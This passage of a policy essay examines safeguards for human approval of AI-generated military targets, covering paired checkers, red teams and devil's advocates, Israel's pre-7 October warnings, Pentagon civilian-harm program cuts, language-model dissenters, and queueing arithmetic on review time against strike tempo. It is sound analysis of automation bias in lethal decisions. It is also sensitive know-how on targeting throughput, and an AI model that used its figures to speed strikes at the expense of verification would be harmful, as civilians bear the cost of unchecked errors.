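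The Israeli military told the newspaper that claims that its use of AI endangers lives are "off the mark". It said the tools have reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation from the military's "big data processing" systems. AP reported that officials also insist several layers of humans are always in the loop, though the military declined to answer the agency's detailed questions.

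The military's answer doesn't settle the matter, because an officer can sign off on a target even when the corroboration rule is weak. Former officials told the Washington Post that senior commanders didn't learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. One doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew. A commander in that position could not tell whether the evidence for a target was independent of the machine, however many people had approved the target. These accounts come from anonymous current and former personnel and do not show how often troops skipped corroboration.

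### Two people and one machine recommendation

Backups fail together when they share a cause. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways jet over Indonesia, a failure the aviation industry had thought so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. A machine recommendation is a shared cause of this kind when both the approver and the checker see it. It makes each more likely to accept a wrong target and pushes both toward the same one.

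Yan's student teachers copied wrong advice 46.8% of the time when they saw it before answering and 25.8% of the time when they answered first. Putting these rates into Swain and Guttmann's formulas gives a rough estimate of how many wrong recommendations out of 100 would get past two such people.

| | Low dependence | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the recommendation first | 23 | 25 | 34 |
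| The approver sees it first, the checker answers first | 14 | 17 | 29 |
| Both answer first | 8 | 9 | 16 |

One person who answers first lets 26 through. Two people who see the recommendation first do barely better at low or moderate dependence, and worse at high dependence. Seeing the same label also makes high dependence more likely, so the fairest comparison is probably between the 34 in the top row and the 8 on the left of the bottom row. The data come from student teachers rather than targeteers, and nobody has measured the dependence between two approvers, so only the direction of these figures deserves much trust.

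A checker who sees the recommendation can still catch slips, such as a mistyped coordinate or an approval of the wrong file, and can stop a colleague who acts without authority. Errors of omission are harder to catch. Skitka's crews missed what the automation failed to flag as often as people working alone did, and a checker looking at the same highlighted truck has no more reason than the approver to look at the warehouse. A command could give the checker a separate task, such as counting the people in the surrounding buildings, but then only one person would be identifying the truck.

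The checker helps most when they have information that the approver and the machine lacked. For the truck, this might be a new drone pass from a lower angle, or a civilian map that does not draw on the targeting database. Yang and Park found that dependence between actions was about 26 percentage points lower when the actions used different parts of the display. Their result is preliminary and comes from single operators, but it suggests that the checker should not simply read the approver's screen.

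To limit the effect of rank, the junior person should record an answer before the senior one reveals theirs. Both should also know what happens if they disagree, because otherwise the senior officer's view will usually prevail. If a command cannot hide the recommendation from everyone, it could hide it from the checker alone. The middle row of the table suggests this would stop a useful share of wrong recommendations at low or moderate dependence, and the approver's procedure would not have to change.

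## Mandated dissent roles

A person in a mandated dissent role has to argue that the truck beside the warehouse is not a rocket launcher, or that the command should leave it alone, whatever they privately think. A checker can simply agree that it is a launcher and sign. The Catholic Church once appointed an official, known as the devil's advocate, to argue against proposed saints, and people still use that name for anyone with this job. Armed forces usually call a group that does it a red team.

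### What the dissenter does

For the truck, the dissenter first writes the strongest case against the nomination. The dissenter might argue that the "tubes" are pipes, that the truck came from a pumping station at 11:20, and that people have been queuing beside it. The dissenter then looks for evidence to support this, such as footage from earlier days or another drone pass. The approver must answer in writing before accepting the target, either by naming the evidence that defeats the objection or by ordering a further check.

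A checker's yes or no is informative because the checker could have given the other answer. A mandated dissenter objects every time, so the approver can learn about the truck only from the content of the objection. If the dissenter writes "could be a civilian vehicle" on every file, the approver will soon stop reading the objections.

Commands can assign the role to a standing unit, which builds up skill and keeps some distance from the staff it criticizes, but the staff may learn to discount people who always disagree. Commands can also rotate the role, so that one member of the targeting staff plays the dissenter for a week. This takes fewer resources, and the dissenter knows the material, but they also share the staff's assumptions and will be working for the officer they contradicted the following week.

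A red team can also examine only selected targets, in more depth, but its value then depends on how they are selected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and the team has time for 50 files and finds the mistake in 60% of the wrong ones it examines. If the command picks the 50 at random, the team will catch about 3 wrong targets. If it picks files in which mistakes are three times as common, perhaps because the database entries are old, the team will catch about 9. In either case, more than 90 wrong nominations go forward without dissent.

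A legal adviser with a veto can stop a strike, which people in the other roles usually cannot. Under Israel's older procedure, a military lawyer had to approve each target. In the American system, the lawyer advises the commander, who decides. But lawyers usually rely on the file to identify the truck, so a legal veto doesn't give anyone the job of doubting the facts.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

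Researchers have tested devil's advocates since the 1970s, mostly with groups solving business problems in a laboratory. They usually compare this method with an "expert" approach, in which the group gets a recommendation that nobody challenges. An approver reading a machine-drafted nomination is in much the same position. According to Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, past research found that groups did better with a devil's advocate than with the expert approach. Groups also did better with dialectical inquiry, in which someone develops a complete opposing plan from the same data.

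Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis supports the first finding. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two techniques in 25 groups doing a complicated planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. For the truck, an opposing plan might be to follow it for a day, an option that a ranked list of targets leaves out.

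Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that people can get the full benefit of dissent by assigning it. In an experiment that she describes in Spirituality & Health (2018), participants considered a compensation case and read arguments that the researchers had written but presented as other people's. Two of these people shared the participant's preference for a low payment. In the conditions with dissent, a third argued for a high one. Some participants believed that this was the person's real opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but participants who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held.

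Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps to know what the devil's advocate really thinks. The advocate's own opinion matched the assigned one, contradicted it or was unknown, and the researchers compared the number and quality of solutions participants proposed. Sincere dissent worked better than all three versions. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. She adds that one sincere challenger frees others from the pull of a unanimous majority, even if the challenger is wrong.

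These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether people caught a mistake. They also mainly compared assigned with sincere dissent, so assigned dissent may still be better than none, as Schwenk's results suggest. But participants found extra reasons for their own side, so an approver who answers a role-played objection could become more certain about a wrong target.

A command can sometimes find a sincere dissenter instead of appointing one. If three analysts each record a judgment before discussing the truck, and one writes "cannot tell", that analyst should argue the case against. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and others in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed beforehand. The command then needs to appoint a devil's advocate only when everyone agrees, although that is also when a shared mistake is hardest to see. Real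 disagreement may also do harm, because De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more conflict over their work performed worse, though that may be because struggling teams argue more.

Intelligence agencies have also tried to build dissent into a procedure. In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists several explanations, marks the evidence that contradicts each one, and favors the explanation with the fewest contradictions. Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested the technique in 2019 with 50 intelligence analysts. Those trained in it did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias toward a favored explanation was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. The analysts worked on one artificial problem, and no second person argued with them, so the study provides little evidence about red teams. It does suggest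 that requiring analysts to record contrary evidence on a form is a poor substitute for having someone who is motivated to look for it.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence created its devil's advocate unit after the October 1973 war. Before the war, senior analysts had explained away signs that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. The job of the unit, called Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely"), is to challenge the military's own assessments.

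In September 2023, the prevailing assessment was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet. The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate unit argued against it four times in a week, according to a Channel 12 report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent written notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September. He also made his case at an annual intelligence assessment session on the 26th and at a debate before the head of military intelligence on the 27th, ten days before Hamas's 7 October attack.

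The account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December, when he had good reason to emphasize his own warnings. But others had warned too. National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reports two warning documents from military intelligence before the attack, possibly the same notes, and two from the Shin Bet security service. Another was due to go out on 8 October.

The unit was independent and had direct access to the top leadership, and its head seems to have believed what he wrote. But as far as the published account shows, nobody had to answer him. His warning was also too general to tell commanders where to send troops. He expected a confrontation soon because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

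Others had more specific evidence. Fabian's *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer* reports that on 19 September the signals intelligence unit, 8200, issued a dossier on Hamas exercises rehearsing raids on Israeli towns and military posts. A noncommissioned officer in the unit then warned several officers by email that Hamas had practised its invasion plan and could carry it out on command. Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, dismissed her warnings as "completely imaginary".

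In a court petition against his removal from the army, Amidror says he started a discussion to challenge the prevailing view. According to Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed*, he did not invite the noncommissioned officer or let her present her assessment, and he acknowledges that it was scheduled only for after the holidays. He denies any professional failure, and the army disputes his account. Israel therefore had an official dissenter with a general argument and a sincere dissenter with detailed evidence, but the published accounts do not mention anyone bringing them together.

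On the night before the attack, the military saw at least five unusual signs, including activity at the underground command center of Hamas's military chief. *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels* (Fabian) reports that military investigators found officers had judged each sign insignificant by itself. If top officers had seen all the signs together, they might have raised the alert for a limited attack, though not for an all-out war.

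Small doubts about a target can get lost in the same way. Suppose a nomination has a 10% chance of being wrong, and five people each notice something that is twice as likely to appear when a nomination is wrong as when it is right. One such doubt raises the chance of error to only 18%, but all five together raise it to 78% if they are unrelated. Someone has to collect them, and a dissenter is better placed to do that than an approver who sees only the finished file.

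### Red teams in American targeting

In 2018, Congress required the Pentagon to write a policy on civilian harm. Four years later, after press reports on botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon released an action plan with reforms across the military, as Just Security recounts. One aim was to stop forces from misidentifying targets, partly by using red teams. Under the plan, a red team works independently and continuously, and at times as a deliberate step in the targeting cycle.

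DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reviewed the plan in a May report. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, whose first course ran for almost six weeks in 2023. Joint Special Operations Command had written its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence gave commands expertise they did not have to maintain themselves. Progress was still slow. Fourteen Pentagon organizations had trouble hiring and training qualified people, and the military had no established career path for skills such as red teaming.

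In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed eliminating the center or cutting it sharply. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had already stopped. The steering committee met seven times between December 2022 and December 2024 but had not met again by September 2025. The Army ended funding for red-team instructors, and the center lost many staff and leaders. The Joint Staff said it closed the red-team courses because they fell short of a funding threshold. It was exploring replacement training with a center at the University at Albany.

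The center shrank from 40 people to nine, according to The Intercept's reporting, cited in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. Wes Bryant, its former chief of harm assessments, told The Intercept (2026) that it now has "little to no influence" on operations and survives so that the Pentagon can claim to follow the law. The Intercept had reported in May that he called the inspector general's report a "whitewash". Bryant was among those who lost their jobs, so he is not a neutral witness, but the inspector general also warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own policy.

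The Pentagon disputes part of this. Its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, replied that the department complies with the law because the center still has full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and the inspector general left both recommendations open. A spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions were pending. At a House hearing, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganization rather than an attempt to end the program, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

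Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep the program, and the backlash may lead to a partial restoration, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026). The article reports that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts. The cuts may have contributed to these deaths, but US forces were also fighting a much larger war than before.

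Nobody seems to have measured how well the red teams worked. The inspector general checked which of the plan's 133 actions the department had completed, not how many wrong targets anyone had stopped. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended that the Pentagon set performance measures for the plan, but the Pentagon did not agree. The program's advocates therefore had little data to defend it with when the cuts came.

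### A machine as the dissenter

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Software could at least produce objections as fast as other software produces targets. A language model could draft a case against each of 1,000 nominations in an hour, and fear of a superior or concern for a career would not hold it back.

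In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested a version of this with groups who made decisions with help from an AI system. A language model played devil's advocate, arguing against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion. Only some versions could converse with the group. When the model argued against the AI's recommendation, there was some evidence that groups relied on the AI more appropriately. Participants mostly did not report a much heavier workload, and they rated the conversational versions as more collaborative and of higher quality. This is encouraging for targeting, where the approver may trust the AI's recommendation too much. But the participants were not military staff and were not deciding on strikes.

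A program told to object is a pure case of assigned dissent, since nobody thinks it believes its objections. If Nemeth is right about role-playing, approvers may answer those objections without taking them seriously. They may also give them too much weight, because the student teachers who copied GPT-4's wrong advice were responding to fluent prose, and a model can write equally fluent prose against a correct target. A program that argues equally well against correct and incorrect targets will make approvers more hesitant but no better at telling the two apart.

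The machine dissenter may also share the recommender's errors. If both had read the old database entry for the school in Minab, the dissenter could have produced objections about timing or weather but none about whether the place was a school. A defense official claimed that Maven offers a "better layer of protection" for civilians, according to The New Republic. But a check inside the targeting software is only as independent as its data, whereas the teams that mapped civilian surroundings brought their own information. The Pentagon would need to test both the software and a human team on old targets whose identity it has since confirmed to know which protects civilians better.

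It is probably safer to have the model search for contrary evidence than write arguments, because the approver can look up a dated image much more easily than they can weigh a well-written paragraph. For the truck, the model could list every record that conflicts with "launcher", each with its date and source, and state when it finds none. Palantir's check on the intelligence behind targets works roughly like this, raising an objection only when it finds something.

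### What makes a dissenter effective

Dissenters need the raw evidence. Suppose a dissenter with access to the full video and other databases finds a concrete contradiction in 60% of wrong nominations and 5% of correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, that dissenter raises 60 justified objections and 45 unjustified ones. A dissenter who sees only the approver's summary page might find a contradiction in 10% of wrong nominations and still 5% of correct ones, which gives 10 justified objections and 45 unjustified ones. Approvers would be right to take the first dissenter seriously, since more than half of those objections are justified, but they would soon learn to ignore the second because most of that dissenter's objections are not.

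Dissenters also need time and a standard for judging their objections. An objection made after the approval is only a record for investigators. An objection such as "this might not be a launcher" is hard to settle unless the command has decided how sure it must be of a target's identity. The inspector general found that the Joint Staff had not set the confidence levels that commanders need before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never called for it to do so.

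Rank helps a dissenter get a hearing, but the Israeli unit's notes went to the most senior people in the country and apparently changed nothing. A duty to reply might have helped more. An approver who has to write "we saw the launch tubes at 14:06" must at least go back to the video, and if they can't write such a sentence, they have a reason to wait. Dissenters also need protection. A junior officer should report to someone other than the approver they contradict, and their evaluation should not depend on how often the approver agreed with them. It also should not depend on how many objections they raised, because that would encourage them to invent some.

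Whether an objection stops a strike or only delays it matters most when the target is correct. If each of the first dissenter's 105 objections stopped a strike, the command would lose 45 correct targets to prevent 60 wrong strikes, or 0.75 for each wrong strike prevented. That is a much better ratio than the indiscriminate extra step achieved, but it rests on assumed figures for a very good dissenter. If the second dissenter's objections also stopped strikes, the command would lose 4.5 correct targets for each wrong strike prevented.

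If an objection only delays the strike until another drone pass, many of the 45 correct targets can still be struck, though some of the moving ones will have left. But an impatient commander can wait out a delay. As a compromise, most objections could trigger one further check, and only a few specific findings, such as an image newer than the database entry that shows a different use of the site, could stop the strike. Only an officer above the approver could override a stop, and would have to sign the reason.

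## The cost in time and workload

Every safeguard for an approver's judgment takes somebody's time. Writing a reason takes seconds, another drone pass takes minutes, and a checker has to be on shift. Commanders buy targeting software largely to save time, so they will judge a safeguard partly by the strikes it delays. Whether they have time for one depends on how quickly targets arrive, how many approvers share them, and how long each target will stay in place.

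### How fast targets arrive

The best-documented figures come from the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of 8 April that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Some accounts give this number as a joint US and Israeli total for the first month. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, repeated the count at a conference and said the strike missions had used Maven Smart System, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Over 38 days, 13,000 targets is about 342 a day, or one every four minutes.

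*Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives figures of over 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours and 300 to 500 a day later. On the first day, US forces worked from a target list that Central Command had long maintained. Staff had done much of the work before the war, so the first-day figure does not show how quickly anyone could find and approve new targets.

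It is less certain how much of the tempo Maven explains. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and Claude suggested "hundreds of targets", which would be fewer than US forces struck. The article also gives 1,000 as the total for the first week. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Maven as a key enabler of the campaign's speed, but relies on media reports. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the coverage misunderstood what AI did. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools can do in seconds work that took hours or days, and that humans will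 always decide what to shoot. He did not identify the systems, according to DefenseScoop.

GZERO Media (2026) relays the journalist Katrina Manson's account that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. In Manson's book, an anonymous official says language models made targeting five times as fast, so the two figures may be the same claim. Neither figure measures how many targets people examined.

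*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people in its cell compared with more than 2,000 in Iraq. The corps developed the system in exercises, and most of Probasco's interviewees had helped to build or use it. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss, but nobody claims to have done this.

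| Claim | Standing | One target every |
|---|---|---|
| US strikes on Iran over 38 days | White House count | 4 minutes |
| US strikes on the first day | Widely reported, from a prepared list | 86 seconds |
| Later pace of the campaign | Think-tank estimate | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Approvals in Gaza | One officer's account, disputed | 20 seconds |
| Maven's capacity with language models | One journalist's reporting | 17 seconds |
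| The US Army's goal | A hope | 3.6 seconds |

The figure of 20 seconds per target in Gaza comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who described approving Lavender's targets, and the Israeli military disputes it. At that rate, one person could approve 180 targets an hour. Kahn and colleagues also doubt such accounts and point instead to the confidence levels commanders accepted, but both explanations could be partly right. If commanders had already decided how many mistakes to accept, an approver had little left to check and might well have finished in 20 seconds. Logs of review times would settle the question, but nobody seems to have published any.

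Manson describes a similar case in the US Army, where an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is also one person's experience, and the account includes no timings.

The campaign against Iran did not need approvals that fast, at least on average. If approvers had spent ten minutes on each of the 13,000 targets, they would have worked about 2,170 hours, or 57 hours a day. That would have taken about seven people working eight-hour shifts without a break, or about ten with normal breaks. More people would have been needed in practice, because approvers also examine nominations they reject. Even if they rejected half, about 20 people could have done the work.

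### One approver and a queue

An approver's average workload does not show the delays that occur when several targets arrive together. Suppose one approver receives 60 nominations an hour and spends 40 seconds on each. The approver's utilization, or the share of time spent busy, is 2,400 of the 3,600 seconds in an hour, or 67%. Nominations can still queue even though a third of the approver's time is free, because they arrive unevenly and a difficult one holds up those behind it.

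The simplest queue model assumes that files arrive at random around a steady average and that the time each one takes also varies at random. The average wait before the approver opens a file is then

average wait = u / (1 − u) × average time per file

where u is the utilization. At 67%, u / (1 − u) is 2, so a file waits 80 seconds on average and leaves the desk two minutes after it arrived.

Now suppose the command adds a 30-second first look at the evidence before the machine's recommendation appears. Each file then takes 70 seconds, so the 60 files that arrive each hour need 4,200 seconds of work, or 117% of the approver's time. The approver finishes about 51 files an hour, and the queue grows by about nine an hour. After four hours, 34 files are waiting, and a new one will wait 40 minutes.

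| Arrangement, at 60 files an hour | Average time per file | Utilization | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver, no first look | 40 seconds | 67% | 80 seconds |
| One approver, first look on one file in five | 46 seconds | 77% | about 150 seconds |
| One approver, first look on every file | 70 seconds | 117% | grows without limit |
| Two approvers, first look on every file | 70 seconds | 58% each | about 36 seconds |
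| Two approvers, no first look | 40 seconds | 33% each | 5 seconds |

Taking a first look at one file in five adds an average of six seconds of work per file but about 70 seconds of waiting, because it uses up nearly a third of the approver's spare time. If arrivals rise by a quarter, to 75 an hour, the average wait is 200 seconds without first looks and almost 18 minutes with them. A command that tested the procedure only on a quiet day would therefore underestimate the delays on a busy one.

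Two approvers who take a first look at every file handle the average file in 106 seconds, including the wait, compared with 120 seconds for one approver who never takes a first look. Two approvers without first looks would need only 45 seconds, so the first look adds about a minute, which is less than the time the second approver saves.

The assumed 30 seconds may be too high, since approvers have to study the evidence anyway. The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output took no measurably longer than those who saw it from the start. In the word puzzles, volunteers who saw only the evidence took about 20 seconds longer than those given a recommendation without evidence. Adding 20 seconds to each file would still keep a single approver busy 100% of the time, and the queue would never reach a stable length.

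The example also leaves out the work of resolving disagreements, which could take as long as the first look. In the earlier example with unrelated errors, the approver and the machine disagreed on 26 files in 100. If each disagreement takes two minutes to resolve, that adds 31 seconds to the average file. Two approvers would then be busy 84% of the time, and three would be busy 56% of the time. A command that allows time only for the first look will leave its approvers no time to act on what they notice.

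An approver is unlikely to let 34 files pile up, because it is easier to glance at each video for three seconds and record whatever the machine will probably recommend.

### How busy is too busy

Researchers who study people controlling several drones or robots do a similar calculation, which they call fan-out. Suppose a drone needs 40 seconds of the operator's attention and then flies for two minutes by itself. In theory, one operator can look after

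(120 + 40) / 40 = 4 drones

If each turn takes 70 seconds, the number falls to 2.7. An approver who has ordered extra drone passes on several trucks is in a similar position, because each open file will need attention again.

Operators cannot reach these numbers in practice, because two drones may need help at the same moment and the operator has to remember what each one was doing. In simulator studies, performance has tended to decline once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. Designers often use this figure as a ceiling, though it is a rule of thumb that varies with the task. By that rule, the approver who spends 40 seconds per file is already near the limit, and judging one file in five before seeing the machine's recommendation would push them past it.

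Utilization measures how much of the time a person is working, not how hard the work is. Researchers usually measure effort by asking people to rate it. In NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, people rate several aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and the ratings are combined into a score out of 100. Researchers can also give people a second, less important task and see how much of it they miss.

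These measures can give conflicting results. In the experiment with a drone and a ground robot, participants who did everything by hand rated their workload as moderate, yet missed most of the icon changes on their map. An approver might similarly fail to notice a family walking up to the truck. A trial of any safeguard should therefore report how busy approvers were, how hard they found the work and what they failed to notice.

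### What time limits do to judgment

A long queue can also worsen decisions, because people who feel hurried seem to rely on the machine more. Gupta describes a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three quarters of the time, and felt more confident afterwards. When the researchers imposed a 30-second time limit, the odds of people following a faulty AI rather than overriding it roughly tripled.

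Tripling the odds of following wrong advice less than triples the rate. If someone follows half of all wrong advice, tripling the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 raises the rate to 75%. Someone who already follows three quarters would go to 90%. Gupta's article is an opinion piece and does not give the rate without the time limit, and the participants were not choosing targets. The pathologists who estimated tumor cells also gave the AI more weight under a ten-second limit, though the shift was smaller.

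The effect of time pressure could be large enough to cancel a safeguard's benefit. In the meal experiment, forcing functions cut the share of people who chose the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%, which roughly halves the odds. If a time limit then tripled the odds, the share would rise to about 73%, higher than with neither the safeguard nor the time limit. Effects from different experiments may not combine this neatly. Still, a first look that makes the queue longer could create the hurry that leads approvers to accept wrong recommendations.

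Clinicians also worry about procedures that slow them down. For *If I Had All the Time in the World*, researchers at a Danish university showed six ophthalmologists a prototype that hid the AI's findings until the doctor had examined the image. It also asked for a written reason when the doctor found something wrong, and showed the AI's finding when the doctor saw nothing but the AI did. Three expected the prototype to improve their diagnoses but slow their work. The other three did not think their diagnoses could get more accurate.

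The doctors' main objection was that they would lose the time saved by the hospital's existing software, which puts a green label on patients whose eyes look healthy. Many patients have nothing wrong, and doctors who trust the label can move through those images quickly. Without it, one doctor said, she would have to "analyse every image as new". Another rejected written reasons outright because they would prolong the whole process.

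Four of the six doctors thought the contrary finding would be the most useful step for catching something they had missed. It also adds little work, because it interrupts the doctor only when the two answers differ. That is not enough for someone approving targets, because the most dangerous case is a wrong target on which the approver and the machine agree. The researchers recommend turning such safeguards on periodically rather than keeping them on, which would also suit a targeting desk with too few approvers. But the study recorded doctors' opinions of a prototype and did not time them using it.

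### The Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has published some of the few figures comparing the speed of military staff and machines. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are two-week experiments in Las Vegas in which software teams watch battle management crews at work, build tools for them and compare the results.

In the second sprint, in July 2025, the task was to choose a weapon for a target that had already been identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and were about as accurate. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force recalled somewhat different figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, with the machine producing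 ten options in about eight seconds and the operators producing three in 16 minutes. He added that not all of the machine's options were workable. One type of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, so 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. One change to the algorithm would have raised that rate to over 90%. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 300 options would need 50 minutes per problem, three times as long as the operators took to write three of their own. The machine saves time only if people look at just a few of its options, and then the software's ranking determines which ones they see.

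In the third sprint, in September 2025, people and tools produced whole courses of action, such as a plan for an airstrike or for moving aircraft from a damaged base. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard, Henley reports for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

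The comparison overstates the machines' advantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave several reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under heavy time pressure, along with about 20 pages of new material, and people forgot some of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data in advance. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting one to a minute would shorten the whole process by only 7%.

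Neither sprint tested an approver's task, such as judging whether a truck is a rocket launcher, and the published results do not show how often people accepted a bad option. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected workload data in the second sprint, but the announcement gives no scores. Its staff collected workload data again in July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration in Latest DASH*. Henley (2026) writes that the latest sprint showed AI can significantly speed up strikes by taking over heavy data processing. The workload scores would help show whether the people checking the output can keep up.

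### Whether to spend the time on strikes or on review

Delay can get people killed. If the truck beside the warehouse is a rocket launcher and drives off while the operator takes a first look, it may fire that evening. Some Gulf states reported intercepting 80 to 90% of what Iran launched. At those rates, if an escaped launcher fired five missiles, an average of 0.5 to 1 would get through. Iranian launches fell quickly after the first four days of the war, and the Washington Post's sources credited Maven and Claude with reducing Iran's ability to strike back. Faster targeting may have contributed to the fall, but the number of bombs dropped or Iran saving its missiles could also explain it.

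The argument applies only to targets that can move or are about to do harm. The school in Minab was a fixed site, so checking it the week before would not have let anything escape.

Software could also free up time for checking. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that before such tools staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. In an eight-hour shift, 3% is about 14 minutes. If software cut the gathering to half the shift, analysts would have four hours for analysis. If a machine took one minute to draft a plan that took people 19 minutes, a planner could check it for ten minutes and still finish eight minutes sooner.

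The Army hopes to make 1,000 decisions an hour. At 40 seconds per decision, that would take about 16 approvers, each busy 70% of the time. Adding a 30-second first look at every target would raise the number to 28. The 12 extra officers are few compared with the 2,000 staff that the Iraq cell needed, but they must have the training and authority to approve strikes. The military may struggle to find them, given the shortage of targeting staff that Jack Shanahan described.

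But a command can also use the saved time to strike more targets. Manson's account of Maven's growth from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day suggests that this use is more tempting, and GZERO Media summarizes her view that the ability to verify is quietly eroding. The Danish hospital adopted AI partly to relieve its doctors, but patient numbers kept growing, and one ophthalmologist said that "efficiency is king".

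Officials say they want both speed and care. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the conference that humans and machines each make mistakes alone and that he wants to team them to reduce errors. Summers thinks Western militaries cannot keep their current form of human oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants them to redesign it, and he wants allied governments to agree on which judgments must stay human before they fully integrate the systems. For a targeting desk, that could mean setting a minimum review time first and letting it limit the number of strikes, rather than setting the number of strikes first and reviewing in whatever time remains. If a command has ten approvers and wants ten minutes per target, it can review about 340 targets a day, which is close to what US forces struck in Iran.

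### Hours, minutes and seconds

The designs fit some kinds of strike much better than others.

| Setting | Time available | Designs that fit | Designs that are too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike on a fixed site | Hours or days | Judging first, independent double assessment, red team, written reasons | None |
| Fleeting target, such as a launcher | Minutes | Short first look, second approver working in parallel, prompts on warning signs | Red team, long written case |
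| Defence against incoming missiles | Seconds | Limits set in advance, a person who can stop the system, test cases in exercises | Any pause before each shot |

For planned strikes, time pressure is mostly a choice. Reviewing 1,000 sites on a standing list for half an hour each, using a recent image and without the old classification, would have taken 500 hours, or a week's work for about a dozen people. The reviewers would probably not have caught everything, but they could have seen the soccer pitch in the 2018 images of Minab.

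Waiting in the queue can let more fleeting targets escape than the look itself does. Suppose launchers stay for ten minutes on average after detection and leave at random. In the queue example, with a single approver, a first look on one file in five delays the average file by 77 seconds. Because of this delay, about 12% of the launchers that would still have been there will have gone. A second approver avoids this loss. Both can look at the same file at once, without seeing each other's answers, which takes little longer than one person looking. But this doubles the working time per file, so the command needs enough people for the busiest hour. Longer checks should then depend on warning signs, such as an old database entry or people nearby.

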